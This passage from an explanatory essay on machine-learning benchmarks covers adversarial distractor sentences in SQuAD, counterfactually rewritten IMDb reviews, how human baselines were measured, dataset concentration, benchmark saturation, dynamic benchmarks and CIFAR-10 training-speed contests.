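4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

This leaves up to five sentences per question. The researchers tried each on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

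A passage in the article on Super Bowl 50 says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. A model called BiDAF correctly answered Elway when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. The researchers then added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, and BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean. The new sentence mentions a quarterback, a number close to 38 and a name similar to Super Bowl, but it is about a different game and doesn't give anyone's age.

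Across sixteen published models and 1,000 questions from the development set, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The researchers examined four of the models closely. When one of these got a question wrong that it had previously answered exactly right, it took its new answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases.

People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but comparing this drop with the models' is unfair because keeping the worst of up to five attempts also counts ordinary slips. Only 27.3% of people's new mistakes came from the added sentence. Jia and Liang therefore ran a second version with one approved sentence chosen at random, which gives a fairer comparison. People scored 89.2 on it, a loss of 3.4 points. The sixteen models still lost far more, nearly 29 points, and averaged 46.6.

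Training BiDAF on passages with such sentences helped mainly against passages of the same kind, where its score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. The researchers then moved the added sentence to the beginning of the passage and used other false answers, such as Charles Babbage in place of Jeff Dean. The retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a few names as answers.

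Wikipedia doesn't contain sentences like the one about Jeff Dean, so a program that looks things up there will rarely encounter one. The drop to 36.4 therefore doesn't show how often a model would fail in use, but it is evidence about how the models found their answers. If a model had worked out who was 38 in which game, the extra sentence would have made no difference.

The sixteen models all date from 2017 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about those of 2026. SQuAD 2.0 provides a related test of current models, because its unanswerable questions also come with a tempting wrong answer in the passage. In the SAGE-QA experiment, Claude and Gemini wrongly answered only about one in ten of those questions, and even those mistakes may mostly come from labelling errors in the data. When Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of the supposedly unanswerable questions in 2018, they found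 that 7% had an answer in the passage. If that share is typical and the models answered those questions, they were fooled only a few per cent of the time. However, a sample of 100 leaves a wide margin of error, and an unanswerable question isn't quite the same test as an added sentence. The weakness also hasn't vanished everywhere, since some freely downloadable models in that experiment did much worse before special training.

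### Reviews rewritten to reverse the verdict

On IMDb, a classifier can use a different kind of shortcut. Reviewers tend to rate horror films lower than romantic ones, so the classifier can gain accuracy from the word "horror" without identifying any opinion in the review. An ordinary test set won't reveal this because its reviews follow the same pattern.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to turn negative reviews into positive ones and positive into negative, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Where one reviewer had described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and given it 3 stars out of 10, the worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and 3 stars to 8, and left the rest of the sentence alone. A rewritten review of a horror film is still about a horror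 film, so the genre no longer helps a model predict whether the review is positive.

The researchers collected rewritten versions of about 2,400 reviews and kept 488 of them for testing. The table gives the accuracy of models trained only on original reviews.

| Model | Training reviews | Original test reviews | Rewritten test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier that counts words | 1,707 | 80.0% | 51.0% |
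| Linear classifier that counts words | 19,000 | 87.8% | 60.9% |
| Bi-LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order | 1,707 | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Bi-LSTM | 19,000 | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| BERT | 1,707 | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | 19,000 | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The smaller linear classifier did no better than chance on the rewritten reviews. The words it relied on most included "romantic", "lives" and "both" for positive reviews and "horror", "script" and "minutes" for negative ones. BERT lost only about five points with either amount of training. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a larger body of text helped BERT, since the accidental patterns of film reviews may not hold in that text.

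Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because the rewritten reviews also differ from the originals in style. BERT could tell the two kinds apart 77.3% of the time. Accuracy also drops in the other direction, since a linear classifier trained on rewritten reviews got 91.2% of the rewritten test reviews right but only 58.3% of the originals. The experiment therefore partly measures the ordinary loss of accuracy when a classifier is tested on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on.

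Better evidence that the shortcuts do harm comes from Kaushik and colleagues, who trained BERT on 3,400 reviews, half of them rewritten, and compared it with BERT trained on 3,400 originals. The mixed training set raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews, which are mostly about restaurants and other local businesses. Words like "horror" mean little in a restaurant review, so a model that has stopped relying on them is likely to do better on such reviews.

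In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers rather than crowdworkers rewrite the reviews. One negative review calls a film's premise promising and its gags copious, but says it all fails to connect with the audience. The positive version calls the premise perfect and the gags hilarious, and says the film creates a deep connection. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on 488 reviews rewritten this way. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the rewritten reviews, so they found the new texts about as easy to judge.

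Gardner and colleagues also found that BERT labeled both versions of a review correctly 77.8% of the time, which leaves at least one mistake in 22.2% of pairs. BERT's error rates on the two versions, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to 22.0%, so it can hardly ever have mislabeled both versions of the same review. Because the two versions have opposite correct labels, getting only one wrong means giving both the same label. BERT therefore gave the same answer in roughly one pair out of five, even though the reviewer's opinion had been reversed.

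Gardner and colleagues point out that a good result on rewritten reviews can't prove that a model has no weaknesses, though a bad result does reveal one. A good result is limited in this way since nobody can write every possible variation of a review.

There is good reason to expect a small loss in accuracy from current models, though a test is needed to confirm it. The loss shrank from about 27 points for the linear classifier to five for BERT on the same 19,000 reviews, and BERT is tiny by the standards of 2026. A chatbot that labels reviews without training on IMDb also can't have learned patterns peculiar to that dataset from its training set, though it may have learned similar ones from other reviews. Anyone who runs the test should give the model the two versions of each review separately and count the pairs that get the same verdict, because that number is easier to interpret than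 the drop in accuracy.

### What SQuAD's questions leave out

A model that passes every test so far would still only have shown that it can do the SQuAD task, which is to select a few words from a paragraph.

SQuAD's format lets a program mark the answers. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, object that automatic marking restricts what researchers test. People who understand a text can also summarise it, notice when it contradicts itself, say what the writer was trying to achieve, and explain why an answer is right. SQuAD tests none of these abilities, and most of them are hard to mark by comparing strings of words.

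In 2023 Tedeschi and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect explanations from any system credited with human-level understanding, and they reported that good ones were very hard to get. Chatbots now produce fluent explanations on request but, as they also noted, an explanation need not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model that picked Jeff Dean because of the word "quarterback" could still give a reasonable-sounding argument for him.

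A high score on SQuAD 1.1 supports the claim that a model can find short factual answers in an encyclopedia paragraph that contains them. A high score on version 2.0 also supports the claim that it can usually detect when the answer is missing. No SQuAD score justifies the broader conclusion that a model understands what it reads. A company that wants to search its own manuals would still have to test the model on those manuals.

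### How researchers measured people on SQuAD

The claim that models read better than people is based on a comparison with a few crowdworkers. Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated the first human score in 2016 by taking the second answer they had already collected for each question and scoring it against the others. The score on the test set was 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1.

This method puts people at a disadvantage, because the person's own answer is missing from the references. Suppose three workers mark "monsoon trough", "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough". The second answer matches neither of the others, so the human score for this question is 0 EM and 0.67 F1. A model that gives the same answer gets full marks on both, because its references include all three answers.

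Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most human "errors" on SQuAD came from disagreement about whether to include inessential words, and few from disagreement about the answer itself. On the development set, people reached an F1 of 95.4 when the answer was a person's name and 93.9 when it was a date, but only 82.4 when it was a verb phrase such as "returned to Earth", whose start and end are less clear.

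Stanford later replaced the 2016 figure with 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1, the human score that most papers quote. The SQuAD 2.0 paper still attributes the evaluation to 2016 and to a single person's answers, so the increase did not come from a better experiment. The paper doesn't explain the increase, but corrections to the data are a likely cause, because the first figures came from version 1.0 of the dataset and the later ones apply to version 1.1. The sources also disagree about which questions the new figure covers. The SQuAD 2.0 paper lists it under the test set, whereas Jia and Liang describe 91.2 as the score on the development set. The original human F1 was already 90.5 on the development set, higher than on the test set, so if Jia and Liang are right, the human score barely changed.

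Other ways of testing people have produced other scores.

| Who answered | Questions | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker per question | Version 1.0 test set | 77.0 | 86.8 |
| One crowdworker per question | Version 1.0 development set | 80.3 | 90.5 |
| One crowdworker per question, later figure | Version 1.1 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Majority of three crowdworkers (Jia and Liang) | Version 1.1 development questions | – | 92.6 |
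| Researchers with practice (Miller and colleagues) | About 1,000 version 1.1 development questions | – | 95.1 |
| Majority of about five crowdworkers | Version 2.0 test set | 86.9 | 89.5 |

The people who scored 95.1 were the researchers themselves, who had compared their answers to the practice questions with the official ones. The original crowdworkers had no such feedback and could only guess how much detail the dataset's creators wanted. Practice is a natural explanation for the better score, though the researchers were probably also more motivated. The same explanation applies to models, because a model trained on SQuAD sees tens of thousands of examples of how crowdworkers mark an answer.

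On SQuAD, models passed the quoted human score on exact match by March 2018 and on F1 by October 2018. On version 2.0, they had passed both human scores by September 2019. Models have less of an advantage over people with practice. XLNet equalled those people's score in 2019, and ANNA beat it by 0.6 points in 2021. That lead means little because the people answered only about 1,000 questions, from a different part of the dataset.

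### Objections to the comparison

Tedeschi and colleagues argue that claims of superhuman reading were premature. Their main complaint about SQuAD 1.1 is that it scored an arbitrary worker's answers against the other workers' answers, which probably makes people look worse than they are. They also suspect that low pay reduced the quality of the work. Workers earned $9 an hour, and the recommended speed was five questions in two minutes. They recommend training people properly and paying them better, since researchers put so much effort into improving their models.

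The objection about the arbitrary worker doesn't apply to SQuAD 2.0, for which Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote. They allowed workers a minute per question and paid them $10.50 an hour. Models passed the resulting human score as well.

Some of the other problems that Tedeschi and colleagues describe come from SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a small sample of the questions that the models had to answer, as little as 3% in one case. SQuAD's creators scored people on the full development and test sets. Tedeschi and colleagues also say Kaushik and Lipton found that question-answering systems matched answers to stored knowledge without reading anything. That may be fair for some of the datasets in that study, but on SQuAD the model nearly always failed when it was given only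 the question or only the passage.

The objections weaken the claim that models read better than people, but they don't establish that people read better, as Tedeschi and colleagues acknowledge. On SQuAD's own questions, the evidence suggests that the best models of 2018 scored higher than a hurried worker with no practice, and that those of 2019 did about as well as a careful person who had learned the dataset's conventions for answers. On forum posts and product reviews, the same generation of models was still well behind people.

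### Human scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The human figures for the image datasets are even less well supported. For MNIST, papers usually give a human error rate of about 0.2%, which comes from an estimate in work by LeCun and colleagues in the 1990s, not from a controlled test in which many people labelled the official 10,000 images. An error rate of 0.2% would mean 20 mistakes on those images, and 15 of their labels are in dispute. The figure is good enough to show that people find the digits easy, but much too rough to determine whether a network with 23 mistakes or one with nine is better than a person.

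The most commonly quoted figure for human accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 94%. It comes from the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who labelled a few hundred of the pictures in 2011 and reported the result in a blog post. With so few pictures, the margin of error is two or three percentage points, and one person's result doesn't show whether other people would do as well.

A stronger source appeared in 2019, when Joshua Peterson and colleagues published about 50 judgements of each picture in the CIFAR-10 test set, from more than 2,500 people. Individuals averaged about 95% accuracy, close to Karpathy's result. Networks passed that level around 2016, and the best now exceed 99%.

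These scores do not show that the networks see better than people. The students who produced the official labels knew the search term for each tiny picture and only had to accept or reject the picture, whereas people in Peterson's experiment had to choose between ten classes without that hint. The networks had no hint either, but they had trained on pictures that the same students had sorted by the same rules.

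## How a few shared datasets shape what counts as progress

The limits of a single score matter more when much of a field uses the same few datasets. MNIST was the most common dataset at the 2017 NIPS conference, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, and CIFAR-10 was the second most common. Recht and colleagues cited this popularity as one reason they chose CIFAR-10 for their replication.

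### How far research has converged

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how heavily researchers rely on a few datasets. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website that matched papers to the datasets they used. They sorted papers into 133 tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis, and counted 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If n is the number of datasets, x with subscript i is the number of times papers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

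$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n(n-1)\,\bar{x}}$$

G is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a G of 0.60, the value for a task whose papers used one dataset 68 times and four others 8 times each. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that G rose by 0.11 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker in language tasks, where its direction depended on the statistical model.

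Many of the popular datasets came from other tasks. The table gives the figures for the median task in each group.

| Tasks | Papers using a dataset borrowed from another task | Datasets in use that were made for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods, such as transfer learning | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Outside language research, researchers evidently kept making datasets for their own tasks but used older ones from other tasks instead. In image generation, only 7.5% of papers tested their models on data made for image generation.

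Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Koch and colleagues worry that a few wealthy organisations may be setting the research agenda, though they did not test this. They also argue that some concentration makes sense, because researchers have to work on the same data for a while to find out whether a benchmark is any good, and few organisations can collect medical records or recordings from self-driving cars.

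More recent counts cover single research areas. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) surveys work on model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it inputs and recording its answers. CIFAR-10 appeared in 38 papers, MNIST in 21 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, in 18. These datasets were also borrowed, since none was made for studying model stealing.

Many new benchmarks attract little lasting interest. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that, of 3,765 benchmarks with at least one result, only 51% had results from three or more dates.

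### Scores without a use

In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) complained that researchers had stopped asking what their scores were good for. Wagstaff surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, of which 148 included experiments. Fifty-five used datasets from the Irvine repository, and 34 used only those or artificial data. Only one paper interpreted its results in terms of the field its data came from.

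Two of the repository's datasets are used to train models to classify irises and mushrooms. Years of competition on them had no visible effect on botany or mycology, and Wagstaff doubted that scientists in those fields needed such classifiers. The accuracy a classifier needs also depends on its use. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for irises, but someone about to eat a mushroom would want at least 99%.

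Wagstaff wanted researchers to report money saved, lives preserved or effort reduced. One example was a system that detected half of the cases of fetal oxygen shortage early enough for doctors to intervene, with a false alarm rate of 7.5%. For MNIST, if mistakes are independent, cutting the error rate from 0.5% to 0.4% prevents about five misreadings per thousand five-digit postcodes, and a postal service could work out how much money that saves.

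Wagstaff granted that familiar datasets should make methods easier to compare, but objected that papers used different splits, metrics and settings. This is less of a problem for MNIST, CIFAR-10, IMDb and SQuAD, which have standard splits and metrics. A network design that does well on CIFAR-10 may also do well on pictures that people care about, so work on the benchmark can be useful even though few people need a program that sorts tiny pictures into frogs and trucks. But the score still doesn't show how much another percentage point would help a user.

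### Narrow tests and broad claims

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues object to treating any finite dataset as a measure of general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

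Raji and colleagues' two main cases are ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tests. GLUE's creators gathered 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licences, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. Raji and colleagues argue that tests chosen this way can't represent language understanding, because no theory of what understanding consists of guided the choice. ImageNet's gap is geographic. One analysis traced 45% of its pictures to the United States and only about 1% each to China and India.

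Companies have used such scores to make broad claims. In 2021 Microsoft described beating the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, as "an important milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues don't deny that benchmarks are useful, and they accept that GLUE can show whether a model performs well across the tasks it includes. Researchers could therefore respond to the criticism by keeping a benchmark but no longer claiming that it measures a general ability. This is easy for MNIST, which few people would mistake for a test of vision in general. It is harder for SQuAD because researchers call its task "reading comprehension", a name that largely assumes the test measures comprehension.

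### Winners that depend on the choice of tests

Testing on several benchmarks can cover more than testing on one, but the winner may then depend on which benchmarks the organisers include. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem on several collections of tests.

SuperGLUE has eight tasks, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them. Dehghani and colleagues averaged the scores of about 55 models over each set of four. Six different models came first at least once, and the 70 sets produced nearly 60 different rankings of the top three.

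They found similar disagreement on VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks, with 32 models. On average, the ranking on a single task had a Kendall correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking. Kendall correlation is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.60 means that about 80% of pairs were in the same order and 20% were reversed. On some tasks the correlation was negative.

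How scores are combined can also change which model wins. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt compares collections of tests to elections and points out that adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders. Suppose organisers rank models on five tasks and average the ranks. Model A beats B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads. Then C enters, finishing between B and A on the two tasks that A lost and last on the other three. A's average rank worsens from 1.4 to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead.

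| | Rank on tasks 1–3 | Rank on tasks 4–5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C enters | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B, before C enters | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, after C enters | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B, after C enters | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging the scores themselves avoids this problem, but then a task on which scores vary widely can dominate the result.

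Letting everyone choose their own datasets does not solve the problem. Dehghani and colleagues warn that researchers can then pick the data that suit their method, whether they mean to or not. The choices can also vary widely. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) counted 270 datasets in 517 papers on systems that recommend films, products and the like, though the average paper used only about three. A more promising approach is to choose a small set of datasets that reproduces the ranking from a much larger pool, which is the aim of *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026).

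Most of the 55 models in the SuperGLUE experiment were variants of the same basic design, the Transformer, and some differed only in details such as how their builders set the starting values. Models that similar may be almost equally good, in which case small differences between tasks can decide which comes first. The experiment is therefore good evidence against trusting a narrow lead, but weaker evidence that the choice of tasks could hide a large improvement.

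### What a ranking leaves out

Even a stable ranking by accuracy may not help someone choose a model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, use the economic concept of utility, the benefit a buyer gets from a product. A better score brings a reward on a leaderboard only if it raises the model's rank. A user benefits from any gain in accuracy but also has to pay for computing, wait for answers and deal with the model's mistakes.

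In one example, a simple word-counting model is right 78% of the time, a small neural network 81% and a large model 92%. A light model with 85% accuracy might be ideal for someone with little computing power, but it would rank well below the leader, so anyone competing for first place has little reason to build it. An average score can also hide poor results for a minority of users or on unfamiliar text.

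Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards require builders to report a model's size, training time, speed and energy use. Users could then weight these measures by their own priorities and rank the models accordingly. Reporting results for the group a model serves worst would give builders a reason to improve those results.

People did build more efficient models without this encouragement, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge. DistilBERT is 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and keeps 97% of BERT's performance on language tests. A benchmark's organisers can also rank models by efficiency. Jordan, for example, set a target of 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tried to cut the training time needed to reach it. But a leaderboard that ranks models on several criteria can leak more information about its test set.

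### The case for benchmarks

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) defends benchmarks while accepting all the usual complaints about them, including narrow research aims, gaming and results that don't carry over to the real world.

The historical defence of benchmarks is that competition on ImageNet was central to the advances in image recognition of the 2010s, so anyone who thinks the progress was real must accept that the benchmark in some sense worked. Hardt admits that this argument relies on hindsight and doesn't explain why the benchmark worked. Hardt's explanation is that the useful product of a benchmark is its ranking of models. Accuracies change from one dataset to the next, even when the datasets are similar, but the models often stay in the same order. Rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agree with those on ImageNet, which in turn carry over to many other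 datasets. Each model's relative improvement over earlier ones also carried over to ImageNot, a deliberately different copy of ImageNet.

If rankings are the product, a benchmark can tolerate a surprising amount of error. Hardt's group proved that when annotators are unreliable, the best way to get a correct ranking is to collect just one label per example. A short calculation shows why wrong labels need not change the order. Suppose a two-class test has a share η of labels that are wrong at random. A model whose true accuracy is a will then score

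$$(1-\eta)\,a + \eta\,(1-a) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,a$$

A model's measured accuracy rises with its true accuracy as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. With 10% of labels wrong, models with true accuracies of 95% and 93% would score 86% and 84.4%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6, but spending money on more examples instead of second labels for the same ones can make up for that. Real labelling mistakes aren't always random, though, and VGG-19 seems to have learned some of those in CIFAR-10.

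Despite their worries, Koch and colleagues give three practical advantages of shared datasets. A rich institution can pay for a dataset that everyone then uses, which lets poorer groups compete. An agreed measure makes it easy to see whether a new method is an improvement. Researchers can also run the test themselves instead of waiting for slow peer review.

Hardt's argument and the benchmark lottery are compatible if the size of the differences between models matters. The ImageNet rankings compare designs from years of rapid improvement, while many of the SuperGLUE models were close relatives. Hardt limits the claim to single-task benchmarks and also sees a problem with models trained on the web, since some have trained on more test-like material than others. The proposed remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data just before testing.

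Stable rankings can't answer one objection to benchmarks, because they compare only the models that people built. Dehghani and colleagues ask how much progress the same money and effort would have produced with other kinds of model, which might have lost at first to designs with years of tuning behind them. Raji and colleagues give the precedent of chess, which in the 1960s drew AI researchers towards methods that search through long sequences of moves, at the expense of other problems and approaches. Nobody can rerun the 2010s without ImageNet, so nobody knows how much was lost by neglecting other ideas. The case for using benchmarks to choose between existing methods is therefore strong, but the case for letting them determine what people try next is much less certain.

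### When a benchmark stops separating models

A ranking is useful only while the leading models differ by more than chance. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its best models are statistically alike and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are alike but low, they call it stagnant, because a new kind of model may still outscore the rest. Models can pass the human score without saturating a benchmark, since their scores can still differ above it.

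To measure saturation, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test with n examples:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{\sqrt{n}} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. Benchmarks made by experts resisted saturation better. Keeping the test set private made little difference, but the evidence for this is very weak because only four of the 60 were private. SQuAD fits the pattern, because models can get better at answering its private test questions even though their builders can't study them.

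The count of 29 depends heavily on a choice in the formula. Ordinary statistics would divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that very large test sets don't dominate. On a 10,000-example test like CIFAR-10's, this treats the models as if they had answered only 100 questions. Suppose the best model scores 99.5% and the fifth best 99.0%. S is then 0.85, which the researchers class as high saturation. Dividing by n would make S almost zero, and a paired test would also show that a model with 50 mistakes is clearly better than one with 100. When the researchers divided by n for all 60 of their benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, but the order of the benchmarks changed little, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether one is saturated.

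### Replacements that wear out in turn

Researchers usually respond to saturation by making a harder dataset. Fashion-MNIST appeared in 2017 because researchers had come to see MNIST as overused and too easy. It has ten classes of clothing and accessories, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images (*Deep Learning and Machine Learning, Advancing Big Data Analytics and Management*, 2024). It keeps MNIST's format, so a program written for one can run on the other. But the task is still to classify small, isolated images, which makes it harder than MNIST without being much broader. Judging by the model-stealing survey, researchers use Fashion-MNIST alongside MNIST rather than in place of it.

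SQuAD 2.0 added unanswerable questions, so a good score reflected something that version 1.1 had not tested. The replacement was worthwhile even though models passed the human F1 within a year of its release.

GLUE's creators wrote in 2018 that existing methods could not solve it, but models saturated it within a year, according to *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). By 2021, models had also reached the top of SuperGLUE.

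The cycle continues with much harder questions. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues released *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The best model at the time scored 8%. Less than two years later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools.

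### Benchmarks that people keep rewriting

Some researchers have tried to escape this cycle by replacing the fixed test with a continuing contest between people and models. Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench, a website for running such contests. Its question-answering task uses SQuAD 1.1's format:

1. A crowdworker reads a Wikipedia passage, writes a question and marks the answer.
2. A current model answers the same question.
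3. If the two answers share too few words, as measured by F1, the worker has fooled the model.
4. Other people check that the question is valid.
5. Researchers train a stronger model on the new questions and the SQuAD ones, and workers try to fool that model in the next round.

This can expose weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. In an earlier contest, models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Models that scored above 90% on a standard test of this kind scored no higher than 50% on the contest's second and third rounds, where guessing would give about 33%.

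However, scores from different rounds are hard to compare because workers write their questions to fool a particular model. A model with different weaknesses may answer more of those questions correctly without being better overall. For a later round, Kiela and colleagues therefore had workers target two models with different designs. Models also get harder to fool, and in later rounds of the earlier contest, crowdworkers succeeded less than one time in ten.

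Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether dynamic benchmarking would keep producing better models. In their mathematical version, each round's model gets at most a share ε of its training data wrong. People then find all the cases the model gets wrong, and the organisers mix these with the earlier data for the next round. At the end, a vote across all the models' predictions decides each answer.

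The first rounds help a lot. Suppose ε is 5%. The second model trains on half original data and half the first model's mistakes. It can be wrong on 5% of this mixture, and since the first model's mistakes make up half of it, the second model is wrong on at most 10% of them. If the original data represent the cases people care about, both models are wrong on at most 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, of those cases. A majority vote of three models is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, so its error is proportional to ε² instead of ε.

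After that, more rounds may not help. Each new batch of mistakes takes up part of the mixture, so the original data make up a smaller share. A model can then forget some of those cases and still keep its total error below ε. Shirali and colleagues proved that, however many rounds follow, there are problems on which the vote can still be wrong on a share of at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8}$$

With ε at 5%, this is about 0.03%. The result is a worst case, so it doesn't mean every such benchmark will stall after three rounds. To test this in practice, the researchers simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10. They kept only pictures that one network had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible, but the vote's average score never reached it. Runs that started badly tended not to recover.

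Wrong labels make this problem worse, because people look for cases where the model disagrees with the label, and a case with a random label will often be one of them. If the share of random labels is larger than ε, such cases can soon make up a substantial part of the data. On a fixed benchmark, by contrast, random label errors don't change the ranking of models.

Shirali and colleagues also analysed a more elaborate scheme that runs the whole three-round process three times and combines the results. It reduces the error to the order of ε³, but people have to collect new data repeatedly. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports the longest experiment they knew of, which ran for 20 rounds with 550 new examples in each and ended when the models' validation scores began to level off.

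The proof concerns whether the process leads to better models. It doesn't rule out using new, difficult questions to tell existing models apart, which people need to do when a fixed benchmark saturates.

### Looking at how models reach their answers

Researchers can also learn more from existing tests. Two chatbots may both answer a question correctly but differ in how well they reason towards the answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences predict how well chatbots will do on harder questions.

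The researchers took questions from tests of science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and picked out the easy ones, which the three best earlier models had all answered correctly. They then gave a language model pairs of correct solutions to these easy questions and asked it to compare them. From these comparisons they predicted the ability of 16 newer models on the remaining, harder questions. The squared error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assumed that every new model was as good as the average earlier one.

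The method was less reliable in other periods. In mathematics and science, it did no better than that simple assumption in four of ten tests. Language models from late 2024, when used as judges, also underestimated the first models trained to reason at length, which appeared in early 2025.

It would also be of little use for MNIST or CIFAR-10, where an ordinary classifier gives a label and probabilities but no written reasoning. Researchers could try it on IMDb and SQuAD with chatbots that explain their work, though deciding whether a review is positive may take too little reasoning to reveal much.

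## Which uses of the four datasets remain sound

People still use the four datasets to rank the best models, check that a program works, run controlled experiments that need little compute, and support claims about practical use. A dataset that is too easy for ranking the best models can be ideal for checking a program, because the expected score is well known.

| Use | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDb | SQuAD |
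|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking the best models | No | Only with an extra constraint, such as training time | No | Version 1.1 no; version 2.0 only roughly |
| Checking code | Yes, but it misses subtle bugs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controlled experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claims about practical use | Only for digits prepared as MNIST's were | No | Only for clearly favourable or unfavourable film reviews | Only for looking up short facts in Wikipedia |

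### Ranking the best models

On MNIST, the best models make fewer mistakes than there are disputed labels. On IMDb, contamination and differences in prompts make one chatbot's small lead over another hard to interpret. SQuAD 2.0 still separates models that abstain well from those that don't, but the ranking of the top models depends partly on how they word their answers.

CIFAR-10 can still rank methods on harder versions of its task, such as classifying pictures that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. The attacker may usually change each colour value by at most 8 on the 255-point scale, which people barely notice. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that got about 94% of unaltered pictures right but only about 74% of attacked ones, which left plenty of room for improvement.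 The score on attacked pictures is only an upper limit, because a cleverer attack may lower it.

Other contests fix the accuracy and measure the training time. Jordan trained a network to an average accuracy of 94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 seconds on a single Nvidia A100, a common data-centre processor. The 94% target came from DAWNBench, a Stanford speed competition that ran from 2017 to 2020. The clock starts when the program first gets the training data and stops when it has labelled the test pictures.

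Most of the gain came from combining known techniques. Jordan's starting point took 18.3 seconds. Computing the first layer's filters directly from the training pictures, instead of learning them, cut the time to 8.0 seconds. Several smaller changes cut it to 3.83 seconds, and compiling the program cut it to 3.29. The reported time excludes compilation, which can take minutes, so compiling saves time overall only for someone who trains many networks.

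The rules also allow the program to average its outputs over several shifted and mirrored versions of each test picture. Without this step, Jordan's network has a mean accuracy of 93.2%.

| Method | Seconds to 94% on one A100 |
|---|---|
| David Page, 2019 | about 10.4 |
| tysam-code, 2023 | 6.3 |
| Jordan, 2024 | 3.29 |
| Jordan's later version | 2.59 |
| Hiverge | 1.98 |
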